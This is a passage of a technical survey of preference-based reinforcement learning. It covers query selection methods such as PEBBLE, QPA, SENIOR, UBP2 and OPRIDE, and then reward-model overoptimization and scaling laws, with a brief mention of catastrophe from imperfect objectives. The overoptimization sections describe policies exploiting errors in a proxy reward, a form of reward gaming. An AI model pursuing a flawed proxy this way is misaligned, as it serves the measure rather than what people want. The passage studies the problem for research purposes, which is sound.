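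Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the older method on Walker, Quadruped and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs for each setting. They gave both methods the exploration phase and the same rule for choosing queries. PEBBLE still performed better in most settings, by a wide margin on the robot-arm tasks, so its advantage can't come from exploration alone. The main remaining difference is that PEBBLE uses SAC with a relabelled buffer.

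Both methods did fairly well with the teachers that gave correct labels, including the ones that skipped pairs or called ties. On Quadruped, those two teachers were even more useful than the oracle. The oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, so the reward model learns to score them differently, while a tie label trains it to score them alike.

Wrong answers did much more damage, and both methods often performed poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. An error rate of 10% is not extreme, since Ibarz and colleagues' human annotators got 5% to 10% of their Atari pairs wrong. B-Pref tested a remedy much like the 2017 assumption that one answer in ten is random, but it barely helped with 500 queries on Walker.

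These teachers are still programs, each with one flaw. A tired person might be short-sighted, careless and reluctant to call a tie at once, and B-Pref's published comparisons don't cover that combination.

### Where these methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods are usually built on PEBBLE. Cao and colleagues built theirs on it, and every method compared in *PRIMT* (2025) uses it. On its own, PEBBLE now performs worse than newer methods.

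Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, trained PEBBLE on six Meta-world tasks with budgets of only 250 or 1,000 queries, and its average success rate was 53%. Adding their changes to PEBBLE raised this to 86%, and adding them to a later method, MRN, gave 97%. They argue that uncertainty is a poor basis for choosing which clips to show people. A clip of a robot arm that hardly moves can have a very uncertain score, yet comparing it with another clip reveals little about the task and makes a wrong answer more likely. Their algorithm instead picks pairs in which the arm moves a lot and in different directions. It also rewards exploration near states that appeared in the human comparisons, so exploration continues throughout training and stays somewhat related to the task.

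The gap was wider on a physical robot arm. The best PEBBLE policy for opening a door succeeded 95% of the time in simulation and 50% on the arm, while the best policy from Ni and colleagues succeeded 100% of the time in simulation and 85% on the arm.

Comparisons between clips of similar quality also remain a weakness. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) train three policies at once and reward them for behaving differently, which gives people pairs that are easier to tell apart. With a teacher that answers at random when two clips differ by less than 10% in true reward, their method scored about 750 on Walker, while PEBBLE scored about 350. The advantage is less clear with very few queries. In a simple maze, PEBBLE led 33 to 19 after 8 queries, but their method led 146 to 98 after 20. Scores varied too much across the five runs for PEBBLE's early lead to mean much.

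*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) learns a model of how the robot's world responds to actions and uses it to plan towards behaviour likely to earn high reward or reduce uncertainty. Across ten robot-arm tasks, success averaged 76% over the course of training, against 61% for RUNE, which adds an exploration bonus to PEBBLE. Without the uncertainty bonuses and UBP2's query selection, planning averaged 63%, so most of the gain came from better exploration and better choice of queries. When UBP2 chose queries with PEBBLE's entropy rule instead, average success on the door-opening task was 0.1%.

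Researchers have mostly tested PEBBLE and SURF in simulations that give the robot only relevant information. Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, added random numbers to the robot's observations until they made up 70% or 90% of the input. A household robot has a similar problem when it must ignore toys, voices and the room's temperature. PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE all performed poorly with this noise. Letting their networks drop weak input connections and grow new ones improved all three methods in each of five tasks, by half or more in almost half the cases. The random inputs probably also make PEBBLE's exploration reward less useful, since they make a familiar position look new.

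Driss and colleagues also criticise PEBBLE for drawing its query clips from the whole replay buffer, because people may then use some of a limited number of comparisons to judge behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

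## Asking about behaviour the policy currently produces

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) made the same criticism two years earlier in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and measured the problem. They asked why carefully chosen queries often do little better than random ones. They argue that an answer can improve the reward model overall but barely help the policy, because it concerns behaviour the policy no longer shows. They call this *query-policy misalignment*. In their illustration, a robot is learning to pick up blocks, but the person is asked whether robots should avoid harming people. The answer improves the reward model but doesn't help the robot grasp a block.

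The policy-gradient methods of 2017 mostly avoid this problem because their clips come from current behaviour, not from a replay buffer like PEBBLE's.

Hu and colleagues first ran PEBBLE on a small navigation task with a budget of eight queries, each comparing two five-step clips. Clips chosen at random or by ensemble disagreement tended to come from places the current policy rarely visited. Choosing from recent clips led to much better performance. On Walker and Cheetah, they then calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the clips PEBBLE asked about, and found that the likelihood was low. When they restricted the queries to recent clips and changed nothing else, both the likelihood and the policy's score rose considerably. This is good evidence that asking about behaviour the current policy was unlikely to produce had limited PEBBLE's performance.

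They also give a short error bound to explain why accuracy near the current policy matters:

error in the policy's estimated long-run reward ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error over the steps the policy actually takes. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and α is the error from estimating long-run reward with a network. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, an average error of 0.01 per step can add up to 1. The reward model's errors on other behaviour don't enter the bound. The bound limits only the error in evaluating the current policy, so it doesn't show that the policy is close to the best one.

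### Choosing from the latest ten episodes

Their method, QPA (query-policy alignment), changes about 20 lines of PEBBLE's code:

1. The robot acts, and the algorithm stores its experience in the usual replay buffer. A second, small buffer holds only the latest ten episodes.
2. When it is time to ask, the algorithm picks pairs of clips at random from the small buffer.
3. It makes 20 crops of each answered pair, where SURF makes one, and refits the reward model.
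4. It relabels the stored rewards, as PEBBLE does.
5. The policy trains on batches drawn half from the small buffer and half from the full one.

The last step improves the estimates of long-run reward where the reward model is most accurate. Once the queries run out, QPA again samples its batches uniformly from the full buffer. It needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure disagreement between models.

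Hu and colleagues tested it on six locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with a scripted teacher and five runs for each setting. PEBBLE and SURF had the same budgets and chose their queries by disagreement. These are some of the average final scores, with success rates for the door and the drawer:

| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
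| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

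QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods in every setting. The evidence is much weaker for the robot arms than for Walker because results varied so much between runs. QPA's 65% on the drawer has a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. On Humanoid, all three methods failed with 5,000 queries, which shows that the choice of queries helps little when the budget is far too small.

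To see which changes mattered, Hu and colleagues added them to PEBBLE one at a time. Asking about recent clips helped by itself, but the best results also required the mixed training batches. Cropping usually helped. On the Quadruped running task, a buffer of 50 episodes did worse than a buffer of ten, presumably because it included older behaviour. The clips in a very small buffer, however, may be too similar to compare usefully.

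With 100 human answers on Cheetah, QPA again learned better than PEBBLE. The robot trained on these answers ran more naturally than one trained on the scripted teacher's answers. The script counted only forward speed, so it ranked a robot lying down and sliding forward above one standing still.

### What an answer is worth

QPA assumes that a question about recent behaviour is a useful one, without calculating how useful. The ideal measure, which Christiano and colleagues had hoped to use, is the *expected value of information*: how much better the final policy should be, on average, once the person has answered. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define it for systems that recommend products. For policies, the definition becomes

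value of a query = Σ P(answer) × (expected reward of the best policy after that answer) − (expected reward of the best policy now)

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

In the example of the robot judged on speed and smoothness, policy A had speed 5 and smoothness 0, and policy B had speed 4 and smoothness 3. If the designer knows that speed has weight 1 but thinks the weight on smoothness is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8, policy A scores 5.0 either way. Policy B scores 4.3 or 6.4, an average of 5.35, so B is the better choice before any query. If the person compared A with B and never made mistakes, the robot would use A when the weight is 0.1 and B when it is 0.8, for an average of 5.7. The query is therefore worth 0.35. If the person instead answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities, the query is worth only about 0.10, because the answer is sometimes wrong.

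Asking which of two falls is worse would not help here, however uncertain the answer, because neither A nor B falls over. Vendrov and colleagues make the same argument against choosing queries by how much information they yield, since often only a little of that information affects the decision.

Nobody can calculate this value exactly for a realistic robot. The calculation requires a probability for every reward function that might be right, and the best policy after each possible answer. With two possible answers, that means two full training runs for every pair of clips considered, and a million clips make about 500 billion pairs. A query's value also depends on what the algorithm will ask later, so an exact calculation has to plan the whole sequence of questions.

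Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, trained a simulated car in advance for many tastes in lanes, speeds and following distances. While driving, the car keeps a probability for each taste and asks the person to choose between two actions if the answer looks valuable enough. Instead of training a new policy for each answer, the method estimates future reward by averaging the long-run rewards already learned, assuming no further questions. Averaging overestimates future reward when the best actions for different tastes will diverge later, while ignoring later questions underestimates it. Myers and colleagues argue that the two errors partly cancel, and their method scored higher than random or uncertainty-based queries with fewer questions. However, it requires knowing the range of possible tastes beforehand.

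*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies a similar estimate to an agent that incurs a penalty for seeing its rewards. It compares an agent that knows the reward in some state with one that doesn't. If every policy has to pass through that state, knowing its reward has no value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a one-step estimate for assistants that can ask their user a question, and subtracts a penalty for asking.

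### Clips that are easy to tell apart

Choosing recent clips is a crude way to find valuable queries, and it doesn't always work. When Ni and colleagues ran QPA on the six robot-arm tasks they used for SENIOR, with the same budgets, its average success rate was 53%, the same as PEBBLE's. QPA did much better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). This may be partly because a recent clip can still show an arm that hardly moves.

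SENIOR selects directly for movement. It samples pairs of clips from the whole replay buffer and estimates how tightly the gripper's positions cluster in each clip, since tight clusters mean the arm stayed in place. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement, finds the main direction of movement in each clip, and uses the pairs whose directions differ most as queries.

The second part of SENIOR steers exploration with a bonus based on the gripper's position:

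bonus = how common the position is in clips people have compared / how common it is in the robot's experience

A position gets a high bonus if it appears often in the comparisons but the robot has seldom been there. The algorithm rescales this bonus to lie between 0 and 1, adds it to the learned reward, and gradually reduces its weight. When the task was to turn a door lock, the robot had begun to concentrate on the area around the lock after 200,000 steps. A robot using RUNE, which seeks out uncertain rewards, had not.

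The version of SENIOR built on MRN reached nearly 100% success on the door lock with 250 queries, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Across the six tasks, adding either SENIOR's query selection or its exploration method improved on plain MRN, and adding both worked best. Query selection mattered most for the door lock, and exploration mattered most for the handle.

Ni and colleagues then retrained the policies in a simulation adjusted to match their laboratory, moved them to a physical arm, and tried the best policy from each method 20 times per task:

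| Task on the physical arm | PEBBLE | QPA | SENIOR with MRN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 50% | 30% | 85% | 55% |
| Closing a door | 45% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Opening a box | 30% | 35% | 90% | 55% |
| Closing a box | 10% | 35% | 60% | 35% |

These differences are large, but a program answered the queries in the main experiments. A program can easily rank two nearly identical clips, so the experiments don't show whether SENIOR's pairs are easier for people to compare. The results may understate SENIOR's advantage, since performance fell sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong.

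### Ten questions about a fixed dataset

Sometimes the robot can't practise and has to learn from recordings. It then has no current behaviour to ask about, so the useful questions are those that help identify the best policy the recordings can support. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses queries for this purpose.

Choosing queries by disagreement about reward can waste them. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two actions end the task immediately, and their rewards could be anything from −1 to 1. Two other actions have a known reward of zero but lead to states with high rewards. Disagreement is greatest for the first two actions, so the algorithm asks the person to compare them, although the best policy would take neither.

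OPRIDE therefore compares long-run rewards. It trains several reward models on the answers so far, and from each of them a *value function*, which estimates the total reward that follows from a state. For value functions Vᵢ and Vⱼ, it asks about the pair of clips with the largest

| (Vᵢ(clip 1) − Vⱼ(clip 1)) − (Vᵢ(clip 2) − Vⱼ(clip 2)) |

Suppose one reward function values two clips at 8 and 3, and the other values them at 4 and 9. One rates the first clip higher by 5 and the other rates the second clip higher by 5, so the margins differ by 10, and an answer will count against one of the functions. If the values are 8 and 3 against 6 and 1, the difference is 0. Both functions rate the first clip higher by the same margin, so the answer can't separate them. The algorithm retrains after every answer. After the last query, it labels the whole dataset with the average learned reward and trains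 a policy on it. It also lowers the discount factor where the value estimates vary most, which makes the policy rely less on uncertain predictions about the distant future.

With ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged 65 on ten Meta-world tasks, compared with 57 for an earlier method based on information about the best policy and 30 for choosing queries by reward disagreement. Another comparison, on seven tasks, changed only how OPRIDE chose its queries. It averaged 83 when choosing by differences in value, 57 by disagreement about reward and 58 at random. On the hammer task, the score rose from 50 with ten queries to 76 with 20 and 79 with 30, but barely changed after that, reaching 80 with 100.

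However, the recordings explain some of this performance. Each dataset had 1,000 of them, including 50 from a noisy version of a program that could do the task. When Yang and colleagues set every reward to zero, the same learning algorithm still scored 57.5 on a pushing task, against 59.1 for OPRIDE. On a sweeping task it scored 29 against OPRIDE's 79, so the ten answers clearly mattered there.

Yang and colleagues also tested OPRIDE on five Atari games with human answers. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game. OPRIDE scored highest in every game, including 257 in Breakout against 154 for the next best method, but these tests used far more than ten comparisons.

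### Planning towards unfamiliar behaviour

In UBP2, Nabail and colleagues start with no recordings, demonstrations or pretrained models. Before each movement, the planner runs 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions through the learned *world model*, which predicts the robot's next state, and scores each one by

predicted reward + predicted value of the final state + bonuses for uncertainty

The three bonuses are for disagreement about the reward, the next state and the final value. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences, samples new ones near them and repeats this six times. The robot then carries out only the first action before planning again. Once the query budget is used up, the robot stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

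The budgets ranged from 500 simulated answers for closing a door to 10,000 for using a hammer. UBP2's advantage was clearest on some of the harder tasks. With 5,000 queries for opening a drawer, UBP2 averaged 78% success over the whole of training, compared with 38% for MRN. On the hammer task, UBP2 averaged 30% and MRN 7.5%. RUNE did slightly better than UBP2 on the easier coffee-button task.

Removing only UBP2's bonus for uncertain rewards lowered average success across the ten tasks from 76.1% to 75.5%, while removing only its bonus for uncertain movement lowered it to 69.8%. So UBP2 seems to benefit more from learning how the robot's world works than from seeking out behaviour whose reward is unclear. UBP2 did less well when the robot learned from images. On Cheetah, methods without a world model beat it.

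UBP2's rule for choosing queries is harder to explain. It scores each pair by adding the average of the networks' predicted chances that the person prefers the first clip to the standard deviation of those predictions. Predictions of 90%, 50% and 10% score about 0.83, but three predictions of 99% score 0.99, so the rule can rank a pair highly even when the networks agree on the answer. Nabail and colleagues intend it to favour promising behaviour as well as uncertainty. The rule helped, since average success fell to 69.3% when queries were chosen at random, but the published experiments don't show why.

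### Behaviour the policy hasn't found

An obvious objection to QPA is that good behaviour may look nothing like what the policy does now. A robot that has learned to shuffle forward may never learn to walk, however many of its shuffles people compare.

Hu and colleagues reply that the policy and the queries don't both have to explore. SAC already rewards some randomness in the robot's actions. If the robot happens to find a better movement, clips of it enter the small buffer and people can say they prefer it. Removing SAC's reward for randomness made QPA perform worse. They also tried drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the full replay buffer, and performance fell.

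That second test addresses only part of the objection. The full buffer contains what the robot has already done, much of it from when it was less competent. The result is a good reason not to spend scarce queries on old behaviour, but it is little evidence about behaviour the robot has never tried, which QPA relies on chance to find.

SENIOR directs exploration more, but towards positions that already appear in the comparisons. If no clip has shown the gripper near the handle, the bonus won't lead it there. OPRIDE can query any clip in its dataset, however unusual, but not behaviour nobody recorded, and its guarantee requires recordings that cover what the best policy would do. UBP2 addresses the problem most directly, because its planner is designed to try actions with uncertain results, and people can then judge the clips. UBP2 still has to carry out a movement before anyone can compare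 it, which takes practice time and could be dangerous on a real robot.

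## What happens when the reward model has seen too few comparisons

In most of the robot experiments, new answers kept correcting the reward model while the policy trained. Developers of language models often instead collect all their comparisons beforehand, fit the reward model once and then train the policy against it. A reward model that has seen too few comparisons makes many mistakes, and training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. This is called overoptimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

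### A large model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when true preference starts to fall by using a reward model as a simulated annotator. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as better. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked its gold score during optimization.

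They used both reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means more optimization, and the KL divergence from the original policy is

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

with natural logarithms, as throughout. Picking the best of 10 gives a KL of 1.4, and picking the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

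The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves well:

gold score with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. This β is different from the one in the KL penalty. With best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α / (2β), where it equals α² / (4β), so halving β doubles the best achievable score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

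One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top response was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are erratic, so the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

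For the true score to fall, the proxy has to be systematically wrong about responses unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error causes most of the decline. Random errors can't explain it. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance, the true score still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy's.

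In their experiments, a KL penalty made the policy stop earlier but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original policy. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Fresh comparisons should help more. According to their formula, covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. They derived this under simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

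Ensembles can also help when the labels are unreliable. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on data with 25% label noise. When they optimized a policy against an ensemble of these models, with a small KL penalty, the policy's true score stayed close to its peak even after a very long training run.

### Below 2,000 comparisons

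With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models were hardly better than guessing, whatever their size. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Larger proxies generally improved faster past that point, but they didn't need much less data to reach it. This surprised the researchers, who say it contradicts some of their other internal results.

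A small data set also means fewer training steps, so perhaps the proxies had simply not trained for long enough. To check, Gao and colleagues trained some of them on the same 2,000 comparisons four times over:

| Training data | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

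The last two rows involve the same amount of training. Repeating the old comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Even the loss of 0.655 is modest, since a model would get the same loss by giving the correct answer a 52% chance every time.

### Why 2,000 is not a universal threshold

The figure comes from GPT-3 models of 2022 and one broad mix of prompts. A reward model that starts from a better language model can learn from fewer comparisons. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used human labels. After about 580 comparisons, the reward model agreed with the annotators' majority on 71% of new pairs from the same data set. With all of the data, roughly 5,800 comparisons, it again agreed on 71%, or 74% with a shorter training run.

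On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with different prompts and responses, the same increase in data raised the score from 33% to 53%. So 580 comparisons were far too few for unfamiliar material, though they were nearly enough for familiar material. This matters for overoptimization because optimizing the policy moves it away from familiar material.

The choice of comparisons matters as well as their number. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested them all on one of the four, a general instruction-following set. Accuracy varied with how far apart the learned scores of two responses were, and with how well the training pairs covered the differences that came up in the test. Two of the data sets were mostly about safety, so they covered general instructions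 poorly.

Developers can also make each pair easier to learn from. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), a language model writes N responses, and the best is paired with either the worst or a random other one. A larger N widens the gap between the two responses but concentrates the comparisons on a narrower set of pairs, so it helps most when there are few pairs to train on. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

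This doesn't necessarily save human time. The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce, and says that finding the best of N responses takes at most log₂ N comparisons, or four for N = 16. But a knockout tournament among 16 responses has four rounds and takes 15 comparisons. The 2,048 pairs would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary ones. The method saves time only if people can find the best option at a glance, as they might with images. In the experiments, a reward model chose the best response.

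### A square-root law

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

performance ∝ √min(log M, K)

Performance is the gain in true reward over the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL divergence the developers allow.

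The law comes from treating training as a search for the best of many random draws. Suppose the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Someone who could see these rewards and picked the best of 10 random responses would gain 1.5σ over the average response. The best of 100 would gain 2.5σ, and the best of 1,000 would gain 3.2σ. For large m, the best of m responses gains about σ√(2 log m), so each tenfold increase in m adds less than the one before.

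The number of comparisons limits how many responses the policy can choose among with any knowledge. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. In this model, the policy knows nothing about any other response, so it can expect only an average reward from one. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared responses are candidates. Even a policy that knew their exact rewards could gain no more than

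σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

The KL limit restricts the policy however much it knows. Choosing the best of n responses has a KL cost of a little under log n, so a small K rules out a very selective policy. To turn this into a bound, Aouad and colleagues show that for every positive number t,

gain ≤ K / t + t × σ² / 2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K) / σ, which gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K). The policy has to satisfy both bounds, so its gain can't exceed the smaller one.

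A policy can provably come close to this limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, then choosing the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt. This uses no more than M comparisons. The logarithm of √M is half that of M, so for large budgets the gain is at least about 71% of the upper bound. If the answers are noisy, ranking the responses by the share of comparisons they win gives the same rate of growth.

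The model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing two summaries gives no information about a third, however similar. This limitation is important because real reward models do generalize to similar responses, so experiments would have to test whether the law describes them.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A small language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 real chatbot prompts, and the researchers paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. They tested each proxy at ten data sizes between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each size, they had the proxy choose from n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

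With error-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peak scores (R-squared). For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M. The results were almost the same when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the ideal KL-penalised policy. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the error-free ones, the square root of log M still explained 95% to 96% of the variation.

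This is strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and slightly more than the square root did when the labels were noisy. The two curves look much alike because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root did fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with error-free labels.

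The low end of the curve also tells us little about how well a small, carefully chosen set of comparisons would work. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest data set covered only two prompts. It was also enough for only one training update, while the largest allowed 500. Someone who can collect only 600 comparisons would do better to spread them over hundreds of prompts. Nobody has yet tested the law with human labels, or by training a policy instead of selecting and reweighting the responses of a fixed one. The law also assumes that the comparisons don't depend on earlier answers. For online training, researchers have fitted a power law instead.

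### What the law implies for a small budget

If K is large enough not to matter, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8. Performance is then √2, or about 1.41, times as high. Another improvement by the same factor would take a trillion comparisons. This table gives √min(log M, K) for several combinations:

| Comparisons | log M | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
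| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Under the law, more labels don't help when K is 4, because the policy can't move far enough to use them. With 1,000 comparisons, the policy has already used the information in the labels by K = 10, so raising K to 20 adds nothing. The shift between these two limits is more gradual in practice, since the law leaves out constant factors and a more accurate reward model can still help a little at a small K. The fitted curves also have a free starting level, so they support the shape of the law but not the exact factor of 1.41.

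Optimizing too far is worse than the table suggests, because the formula levels off once K passes log M, while the gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured fell. Developers with few comparisons should therefore optimize less.

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K at roughly log(pM). Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so the formula can't be used to set K, but it does show how K should change with the budget. With ten times as many comparisons, K can rise by about 2.3, the logarithm of 10. A team that cuts its budget from 100,000 comparisons to 1,000 should lower K by about 4.6, which in best-of-n sampling means choosing from about a hundredth as many responses. These numbers don't apply directly to reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that it moves much further in KL divergence for the same improvement.

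Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a similar model to argue that very capable systems pursuing a fixed, imperfect objective tend to cause catastrophe. They too find that the right limit on a system prevents harm and still lets it produce valuable results.

### More training against the same reward model

Policy training needs prompts but no new human answers, so more prompts can be added even when comparisons are scarce. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tried this with more than 200,000 prompts. The reward model's score rose steadily, but results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then hardly at all.

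Sampling more responses to each prompt helped mainly up to about four. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model are the cause. Most of these tests have correct answers, so they are an imperfect measure of what people prefer. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% made performance worse, apparently because good prompts were scarce.

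More data for the reward model helped more. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on solutions to up to 11,000 mathematics questions. For the same total number of solutions, covering more questions worked better than collecting more solutions to each. The labels marked solutions as right or wrong instead of comparing them, but the result supports spreading a small number of comparisons over many prompts.

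### Overoptimization in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it overoptimizes too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They varied the strength of the KL penalty and had GPT-4 compare each trained policy's summaries with ones written by people. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary.

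As the policies moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, policies often did best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, moved furthest and began to worsen almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no overoptimization when trained with IPO.

A small example from the paper shows how this can happen without a reward model. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. In the data, one person preferred A to B, and another preferred B to A. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B have changed relative to each other. If A and B were equally likely under the starting policy, the loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. A policy that picks each half the time achieves this, but so does one that almost always picks C,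 which nobody has judged, and picks A and B equally rarely.

Real data sets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses. In a toy experiment with a single comparison between two sequences of actions, DPO and both variants shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

Among models of the same size, neither of two training statistics, the DPO loss and the accuracy at ranking the two responses in each pair, predicted a policy's win rate. To find the best stopping point, developers have to collect new judgements of the policy's own responses, so a team with a small query budget needs to reserve some queries for this.

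## Proofs of how many comparisons are enough

A proof can show how many comparisons are enough for every task that meets its assumptions, while an experiment shows this only for the robot or language model tested. A proof can also show that no method could succeed with fewer.

The simplest limit comes from counting information. Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate policies and the person wants exactly one of them. A perfect yes/no answer can at best halve the number of candidates. Nine answers can separate only 512 policies and ten can separate 1,024, so the designer needs at least ten. If the person answers wrongly 10% of the time, an answer carries at most

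1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.53 bits

instead of one bit. Separating 1,000 policies takes 9.97 bits, or about 19 such answers.

Both figures assume that each question splits the remaining candidates evenly, but real pairs of clips seldom do. People also make more mistakes when two options are close. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone comparing options whose rewards differ by 0.1 picks the worse one 47.5% of the time. Each answer then carries at most 0.0018 bits, so 1,000 candidates would take about 5,500 answers. With a difference of 0.2, they would take about 1,400. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers, and most of the bounds below follow the same pattern.

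### Asking about the most uncertain prompt

Das and colleagues start with a fixed set of prompts and possible responses. For each query, the learner picks a prompt and two responses to it, and a person chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. After T queries, the learner must commit to one response for every prompt. As in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner knows only an upper limit on the overall size of the weights.

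Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), works like this:

1. Fit the weights to all the answers so far, using the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. For every prompt and every pair of responses, take the difference z between the two responses' features and calculate the uncertainty √(zᵀH⁻¹z).
3. Ask the person about the prompt and pair with the highest uncertainty.
4. Add that comparison to H, and repeat.
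5. After T queries, average all the weight estimates and choose the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt.

The matrix H records which directions the comparisons have covered. It starts with the same small value in every direction, and each comparison adds P(1 − P) × zzᵀ, where P is the predicted chance that the person prefers the first response, so evenly matched pairs add the most.

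Suppose there are two features and H starts at 1 for each. People have compared 100 evenly matched pairs that differ by 1 on the first feature, and one such pair that differs by 1 on the second. H is now 26 for the first feature and 1.25 for the second. Another pair that differs on the first feature has an uncertainty of 0.20, and another that differs on the second has 0.89, so APO selects the pair that differs on the second.

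Das and colleagues prove that, with high probability, APO's suboptimality gap is at most of order

d × √(κ / T)

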